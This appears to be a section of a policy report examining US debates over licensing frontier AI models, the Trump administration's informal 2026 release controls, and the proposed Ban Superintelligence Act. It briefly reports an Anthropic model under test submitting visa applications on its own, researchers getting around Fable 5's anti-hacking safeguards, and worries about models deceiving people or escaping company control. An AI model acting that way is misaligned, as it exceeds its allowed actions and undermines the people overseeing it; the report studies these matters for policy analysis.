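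Altman had not turned against all regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, but added that experience had made him more afraid of regulation going too far. His explanation is hard to check. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a different political mood. OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay than in 2023, since it now had 500 million weekly users and was building enormous data centers. These motives are plausible but unproven. By September 2026, Altman was calling the Trump administration's voluntary review of an OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

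His reversal came after the roadmap and the loss of Romney's licensing proposal, so it cannot explain either. It mattered mainly because it deprived supporters of their best-known witness.

Licensing also depended on Congress's ability to pass any AI law. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that seven bills the committee had approved the year before had stalled at the end of the session. They included measures on technical standards, scholarships and small business, which were much less contentious than licensing.

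### Competition with China

Cruz opened the hearing by saying that America had to beat China in the AI race. Altman thought American models were the best in the world but said their lead was "not a huge amount of time". Smith argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78 percent of people live in neither the United States nor China. If the lead is only a few months, a 90-day review of each new model could use up much of it.

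Competition with China was one of the most effective arguments against licensing, but it was not new. Altman had warned about China in May 2023, in the same testimony in which he proposed a license. The rivalry therefore can't explain his reversal on its own, although senators gave it much more weight in 2025.

A license could also help preserve an American lead. Most proposals would require developers to protect their models from theft, and a foreign government that stole a frontier model would catch up with almost no work of its own. The argument about China is strongest against a slow or unpredictable agency, which is a risk with any license, and weaker against a short review limited to a few models.

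Cruz offered Europe as a warning. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, and that technology and shale energy accounted for nearly all of the difference. Even if the figures are right, they concern decades of regulation in general and are weak evidence of what prior approval of a handful of AI models would cost.

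### Whether anyone could enforce a license

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most developed case against licensing in June 2023. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would train models without a license. The government could monitor data centers for large training runs, but it would have to watch more and more people because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.

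Their evidence was that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years, or in a little over four if costs fell twice as fast. They also pointed to Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Training it took 384 chips two months and, by their estimate, cost less than $1 million. They argued that a license would "at most, buy a few years".

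Supporters of licensing can accept most of this. *Frontier AI Regulation* also assumes the plan works only while training is expensive. But a few years could be valuable if governments and companies used the time to repair vulnerable software or improve defenses against pandemics. Each new generation of frontier models has needed more computing power than the last, so a license could still cover the newest models after older ones had become cheap to reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought enforcing it would still take extraordinary government powers.

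They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of apps rely on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected everywhere. This argument is in some tension with the first one, because a license that nobody can enforce would not leave a few companies in control. Both could be true if honest startups obeyed the law while dangerous developers ignored it. It is easy to imagine developers ignoring the law to train a model like Falcon, but much harder when a run needs a large data center of specialized chips.

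### Capture and innovation

Within days of Altman's 2023 testimony, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, called his licensing proposal a "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. The group argued that OpenAI had billions of dollars to spend on compliance, while a startup would have a reason to stay below the size that triggered the rules. Alex Ratner, the chief executive of Snorkel AI, similarly called the proposal self-serving in AIwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023).

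The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with quite different politics, reached a similar conclusion that July. Its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicted that a commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF preferred to regulate uses of AI such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, and did not accept that AI needed regulation to avoid a catastrophe.

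Supporters answered that a license could be narrow. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), from the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, proposed a tiered system with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A short deadline would help a startup about to reach the strictest tier more than the tiers themselves would. The Center for AI Policy said that Romney's bill, with its 90-day limit and 50 technical experts, would do little or no harm to innovation. It could say that partly because the bill no longer included a licensing requirement.

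OpenAI and Microsoft opposed prior approval in 2025, which would be puzzling if licensing had mainly been a way to protect them. Perhaps the advantage had shrunk because several rich competitors could by then afford a license too. But the objection that licensing favors the companies already ahead doesn't really depend on anyone's motives, since even a sincere proposal can have that effect.

Americans for Prosperity also denied that AI was a "wild west". A month before the hearing, the Justice Department and three other federal agencies had promised to apply their existing laws to AI. That promise is a good answer to worries about discrimination and fraud, which those agencies already police. It does not help much with a model that can assist a biological attack, because the agencies' powers mostly apply after harm has occurred.

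### Open models

EFF also feared that licensing would favor closed systems, which outside researchers and government regulators find harder to audit. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) expected open models to bring the same kinds of benefits as open-source software, and listed models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Whisper as examples. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) added that open models increase competition.

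None of this conflicts with a license that applies only to much larger models. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold in Romney's framework. The framework would also have let developers publish low-risk models above the threshold.

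Licensing does conflict with open release when a model turns out to be dangerous. Because nobody can recall published weights, a careful regulator would probably refuse permission to release them, and researchers and small companies would lose access to the most capable open models. Supporters of licensing can only argue that this loss is smaller than the harm the model might do.

### Free speech and the Loper Bright decision

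Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, said that a government license to write code was "as abhorrent" as government deciding who may write words or speak. Americans for Prosperity asked whether officials would grant a license to GIPPR, a conservative rival to ChatGPT. An agency that controls whether a company may operate can pressure it over its product's output, even if the law doesn't mention speech.

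The best reply is to limit what officials may consider. Under Romney's framework, they could have considered only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against the four kinds of weapon, not its political opinions. *Frontier AI Regulation*'s tests for dangerous capabilities could work the same way, but Altman's 2023 suggestion of a license for models that influence people's beliefs would have invited the abuse that Americans for Prosperity described. Mark and Scher expect the courts to accept a license with suitable procedural safeguards. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes that interest away.

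Another legal difficulty arose in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The court ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

This makes a vague licensing law riskier. If Congress had enacted the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as written, an agency would have had to decide which models were "sophisticated", and a company could have asked a judge to substitute another definition. But the court recognized that Congress may expressly give an agency discretion, so legislators can solve much of the problem by setting a threshold themselves and stating which decisions belong to the agency. Romney's bill did this, setting the threshold at 10^26 operations and directing the new office to design the tests.

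*Loper Bright* came a month after the Senate roadmap, so it did not contribute to the first year of delay. It may have discouraged some legislators later, but that is speculation.

### The political position in early 2026

By early 2026, the main argument in Washington was over whether states could keep their own AI laws. Congress had considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

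Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress in January for a temporary federal framework that would override state laws. In March the White House published recommendations for a light national law that would override them permanently. A coalition letter released by Independent Women (2026) urged Congress to adopt the recommendations. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the Center for AI Policy's permit bill in 2024, signed both letters. Although EFF had also opposed licensing, it opposed overriding state laws because it thought doing so would let a few rich companies set their own rules.

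Supporters of licensing had made little progress in Congress or the states. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which left licensing to a later law, was still in committee. The state laws that the White House wanted to override mostly required companies to publish their safety plans, and none required a license. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the administration began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release.

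## Release approvals by the Trump administration in 2026 without a licensing law

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* describes the vulnerabilities that Mythos found in April 2026 as "zero-days", meaning flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Over the next eight months, without any new law from Congress, the Trump administration cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, delayed the full release of an OpenAI model and persuaded six companies to sign safety commitments.

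### Executive Order 14409

Before the administration settled on a plan, some officials publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. An early draft of the executive order reportedly asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew that draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Technology companies wanted 14 days, Aletihad (2026) reported, and the final version allowed 30.

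Sources differ by a day on when Trump signed the executive order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he approved it on a Monday night and aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, which probably explains the difference. The text published by the White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated Tuesday, June 2.

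In the order, Trump told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports generally described the 30 days as coming before public release.

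The same section of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only what that section authorizes, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing power to require export licenses.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

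On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told reporters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to the Miami Herald. Soon after, a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the fullest legal account. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

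Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if the government held every company to this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model.

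Press reports were more alarming, saying the method unlocked the ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not explain the phrase. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction until June 30, when a third letter lifted the license requirement for both models. The standoff had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News'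 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The legal basis and its limits

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The department can impose the requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never with anything like the breadth of the Anthropic directive.

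Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the government to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found both open to challenge.

A model may not be "technology" under the act, which defines the word as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Lutnick did not identify that other item in his letter. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

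Remote access raises a harder problem, because Commerce had taken the position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Anthropic's customers use its models through an API and never receive the weights. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that the department lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes write a bill only to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

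The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown thought the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but knew of no precedent for requiring a license worldwide on those grounds.

Even if the courts upheld all of this, export law would be a poor substitute for requiring a license to release a model. It gave Commerce no authority to stop Anthropic from serving American citizens, who lost access only because the company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. A developer that verified every user's citizenship could have kept its American customers, even if its model was dangerous. The department also couldn't have used these controls to stop a training run by American staff.

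### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limit after seeing a preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman calling this "bad news" and promising general availability as fast as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

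OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. The voluntary framework in the June order was supposed to provide that process. The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. By September the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

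Officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen AI companies in a closed meeting on August 4. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that only the companies present would learn the details and that the framework covered only closed models. Presidential advisers told the companies that the government would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for the time being. A cautious licensing agency would probably scrutinize open-weight models more than closed ones, since open weights can't be recalled after release.

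It was also unclear who was in charge. The White House had not given any one department responsibility for AI regulation, so the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the work with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, the companies agreed to four layers of protection:

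- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest

The accord does not require the government to approve models. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

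In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

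On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks and assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

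On December 3 the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will also aim to convene its board committee by then. The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December 31 target by signing a contract with an auditor, without any audit taking place.

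### Whether this was de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the administration had created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", though it conceded that no single step amounted to one. The table compares the main steps up to that point with the parts of a license.

| Part of a license | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
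|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes, on access by foreigners | No, OpenAI agreed to a request | No, taking part is voluntary |
| Application | An export license application to Commerce | A private preview for officials | The developer asks whether its model is covered and offers access |
| Standard | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test | None published | A classified threshold for coverage; any standard for release is secret |
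| Decision | Letters from the Commerce Secretary | A "green light" in press reports | Not public |
| Appeal | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds | No formal decision to appeal | None made public, and the June order creates no enforceable rights |

The export controls literally required a license, but they applied to two models that Anthropic had already released, so they were closer to a recall than to prior approval.

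GPT-5.6 is the better example of de facto licensing. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with its open launch. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced its main rival to withdraw its best models, and the Center for American Progress reads the controls as an implicit threat to everyone else. OpenAI never said that it felt threatened, but the inference is reasonable given Altman's evident disappointment. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, made a similar point about the August framework, telling Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

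The center also called the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The controls did contradict the order politically, but Commerce did not breach it, because the order did not change existing export powers.

The claim fits June and July much better than it fits the autumn. The accord relies on auditors the companies choose, and the Super Intelligence Force has no legal power to hold a model back. By December the administration had shown that it could stop a release, but it had no settled rule about when it would do so. A developer could not be sure whether silence from the government meant approval, whereas under an ordinary licensing law it would at least know that it had to wait for an answer.

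### The case for acting quickly and informally

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision on Anthropic and that the law did not require them to. The White House has presented the rest of its program as collaboration with industry.

The best defense of this approach is its speed. If a model can find unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them, criminals or spies could do serious damage within days. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release and lifted the last controls in under three weeks. OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would have given officials 60 days for each application, and Romney's bill would have allowed reviews of up to 90 days. Congress had enacted neither, so waiting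 for a statute would have meant doing nothing. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Speed doesn't explain the lack of public rules, however. Just Security suggested that Commerce might be limited to one-off private letters unless the government was willing to consider broader safety regulation. Mayer Brown described another option. Once the department had identified the technical features that worried it, it could have published a control in a holding category of its export list, so that every developer knew what was restricted.

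The Fable 5 episode also shows a problem with deciding without a public record. If the person close to Anthropic was right, officials approved the model and then effectively forced it off the market within days. The newly reported method of getting past the safeguards might justify both decisions, but another developer could not learn from them how strong its own safeguards would need to be.

### Secrecy, favoritism and the courts

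Keeping some of the process secret makes sense, because a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to score well below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a decision takes and what a developer can do about a refusal. In a letter before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted clear rules instead of changing, ad hoc instructions.

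Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to rule out. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration since February over limits on military use of its models, including for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got its clearance eight days after Anthropic's controls ended, which is some evidence against a simple grudge. However, the government gave Anthropic an order, while it made a request of OpenAI.

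Favoritism could also hurt customers, because the June order gives officials a part in choosing who gets a model early. The Center for American Progress imagined the administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this happened, but it would be easy to do and hard to detect because no criteria or list of partners has been published.

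The courts offer limited protection. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June 12 letter, partly on the grounds that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Few other arguments are available because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. Commerce then withdrew the license requirement, so a judge might dismiss the case without deciding whether the government can control remote access to a model. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge in court because it had agreed to the limit on GPT-5.6.

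In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the ability to block unsafe deployments, provided that it came through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and make government approval a legal condition of release.

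## The Ban Superintelligence Act: a permit to train

On September 23, 2026, six days before the White House accord, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. It would also pause work on advanced systems below that level, which companies could resume only with permission from a new federal department.

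Sanders had already raised the idea of a conditional ban. A summary of the data center bill he proposed in March, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support for building it. Under the September bill, the ban would last until Congress repealed it, even if scientists reached agreement. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a bill in the United Kingdom had a similar aim.

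### What the bill would ban

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The definitions cover a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, may have narrowed the first definition during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary they released before the bill's text, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Press accounts of the full bill mention only systems that exceed human performance.

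The difference matters because AI companies thought they were close to matching people. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the bill had been law that day, its "match or exceed" wording might have made Astra illegal. OpenAI would have had a better defense under a definition that required a model to beat people at most tasks.

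Casar also said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign.

A ban on every system with one of these traits would go much further than a ban on superintelligence. A model that bluffs in a card game deceives humans. A coding agent that edits the software it runs on modifies its own functions, at least in a loose sense. Anthropic's 2023 study already found that AI tools could supply some of the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The traits would work better as reasons to examine a system more closely, unless the department set a high threshold for each.

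### The pause and the charter

The bill treats any system trained with 10^25 or more operations as advanced AI. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and ten times the one in the Center for AI Policy's first model bill. Work on advanced systems would stop as soon as the bill became law. According to Stan, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

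The charter is a license in the sense used here because building an advanced system without one would be unlawful. It goes further than the license to deploy that Brad Smith of Microsoft favored in 2023.

According to Roll Call, the department's rules would also have to require a company to submit a plan before developing a system and to get final approval before deploying it publicly. Submitting the plan would be more than a notification, because the department could presumably refuse the charter or attach conditions to it if it objected to the plan.

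The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet department, with a new board to give it scientific and technical advice. The department would monitor advanced systems at every stage from development to use. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted an independent body. A cabinet secretary is less independent, because the president can dismiss a secretary for refusing too many charters or too few. But a cabinet department might get money and attention more easily than a small commission.

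The time needed to set up a new agency matters more under the Ban Superintelligence Act than under the Center for AI Policy's bill, because nobody could train an advanced model until the department was ready to issue permits. The Center's bill allowed 30 months for some of its rules, and a similar delay under the Act would hold up every large training run in the country.

The condition that ends the pause also carries two risks. If Congress gave the department too little money to fill its posts, the pause would continue whatever the evidence about safety. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing weak rules. Congress could limit both risks by specifying which offices and rules had to be in place.

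### One training run under the bill

Take the run described at the start, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. It would use 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it would escape a threshold of 10^26 but count as advanced AI under this bill. To stay below 10^25 with the same number of parameters, the developer could use at most

D = 10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) = 4.2 × 10^12

or about 4.2 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model of almost the same size, Llama 3.1, in 2024 and published its weights. The pause would therefore stop developers from repeating work that was two years old, as well as from training larger models.

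The company cannot begin training during the pause. When the pause ends, it applies for a charter and submits its plan for the model. The plan can describe the size of the run, the data, the security of the data center and the abilities the company expects, but it cannot include test results because the model doesn't exist yet. The company starts training once it has its charter, and the department monitors its work.

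Suppose that halfway through training, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, the model is far more capable than the plan predicted. If its abilities meet the definition of superintelligence, the company has to stop, because the ban covers building such a system as well as deploying it. The company would also have the parameters of an illegal system. Deleting them might be the safest way to comply, though officials might want to study them first.

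A smaller surprise is harder to deal with, such as a model that writes software much better than expected but is still well below the banned level. The department's rules could require the company to pause and submit a new plan, or let it finish and examine the model before release. The department could also make applicants plan for surprises, as the Center for AI Policy's bill did.

A company that expects to lose months if it reports a surprise has a reason not to test thoroughly during training. It might also put high capability estimates in its plan so that no result would count as a surprise. Tests by officials or outside auditors would help with the first problem. The department could address the second by demanding stronger security from any company that forecasts a more capable model.

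If training goes as planned, the company still needs final approval before it releases the model to the public. Until then, its staff might use the model, and the charter and the department's monitoring would limit that use.

### Predicting whether a run will cross the line

The hardest part of the scheme is deciding, before training, whether a run will produce a banned system. The department would know how much compute the run would use, but the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which compute predicts only roughly.

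The two safeguards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, small trial models and a cap on how much each run can grow, would make surprises less likely. The department could not use either to determine where superintelligence begins, because there is no confirmed example to measure against.

The answer would then depend on how much risk the department accepts. Suppose that forecasters give each planned run a 2 percent chance of producing a banned system. If the department refuses every run with a real chance of crossing the line, it approves none. If it approves every run that will probably stay below the line, it approves them all. After ten such runs, assuming that the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed is

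1 − 0.98^10 = 0.18

or 18 percent. A standard that sounds reasonable for one application could therefore be reckless as a policy for the whole industry.

The definition is also ambiguous. A model might beat the average person at most tasks but lose to a specialist at each of them, so the department would have to decide which humans to compare it with. It would also have to decide how to count tasks, since legal research could be one task or a hundred. The sponsors' summary refers to systems that someone can "easily" modify, which is similarly unclear. An afternoon of fine-tuning would surely count as easy, but a month of further training might not.

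Nobody can safely and directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. Examiners would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities, such as hacking, deception and long-term planning, which is probably why the bill mentions precursors. The answer also depends on the rest of the world, since the same model would be more dangerous to a country with poor computer security than to one that had fixed its vulnerabilities.

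Forecasts of a model's abilities become more reliable once the run has begun and there is an unfinished model to test. The department could therefore approve a run in stages, with a fixed limit on compute until the model passed the next set of tests. Further training and better software can raise a model's abilities after a test, so good results halfway through would leave some doubt about the finished system.

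The ban would also apply to models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because its definitions do not depend on size. A small developer could violate the ban by accident without having needed a charter. ControlAI's proposed bans had the same weakness.

### Why supporters want permission before training

Supporters think some of the danger comes before release. Sanders argued that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His office pointed to recent incidents in which companies lost control of their systems, and to the companies' past promises to halt. Casar objected to leaving safety to commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk.

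Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These endorsements show that some insiders are alarmed, but not how many of their colleagues are.

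The case for requiring permission before training is strongest if an unreleased model can do serious damage. Thieves might steal it, the company might use it to build a more powerful successor, or the model might break out of the company's computers. A license required only for release would come too late in each case. In the autumn of 2026, a model submitted visa applications while Anthropic was testing it, which shows that a system can affect the outside world before release. However, that incident happened after at least some training, and rules on testing and internal use might have prevented it without a permit to train.

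Training is also easier to observe than the use of a model. A frontier run needs a large data center and weeks or months of computing, whereas people can copy a finished model in minutes. An official who acts before training has to deal with a few companies rather than everyone who might later obtain the weights.

### Objections from industry and from supporters of control at release

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. They worry that Chinese developers would keep training while American ones waited. The harm to the United States would depend on the length of the pause, which the bill does not fix, and on the size of the American lead. President Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, a pause of a few months would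 do less harm than opponents fear, though a two-year pause might still eliminate the lead.

Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require cooperation with China, and compared it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. But in the treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, both countries agreed to destroy missiles and accept inspections, and the United States did not destroy its own first. The comparison supports a joint ban better than it supports an American pause before China has agreed to anything.

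Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also urged the two leaders to agree on basic inspections and safety standards.

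People who prefer control at release object instead that the evidence is much better once a model exists. An official can measure a finished model's skill at hacking or biology but has to guess at it from a plan, and a cautious official may refuse harmless runs. The loss from those refusals is hard to see, because nobody learns what the missing models would have done. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and hoped that the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs, but some of those might come from general-purpose models above the threshold.

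That is a good argument for a second review at release, which this bill also includes and which Schiff's MONITOR Act makes the main check. It is a less persuasive argument against controlling training at all, because officials can require protection against theft, tests during the run and a working way to stop it without predicting a model's exact abilities. A permit based mainly on those precautions would be easier to administer fairly than one based on a forecast of superintelligence.

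### Prospects in the next Congress

Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much narrower AI rules. The bill will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump, who will still be president, told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

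A complete version of the Act is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029. The charter or the reviews during training might have a better chance of passing as amendments to a narrower bill, because neither requires a national pause or a new cabinet department.

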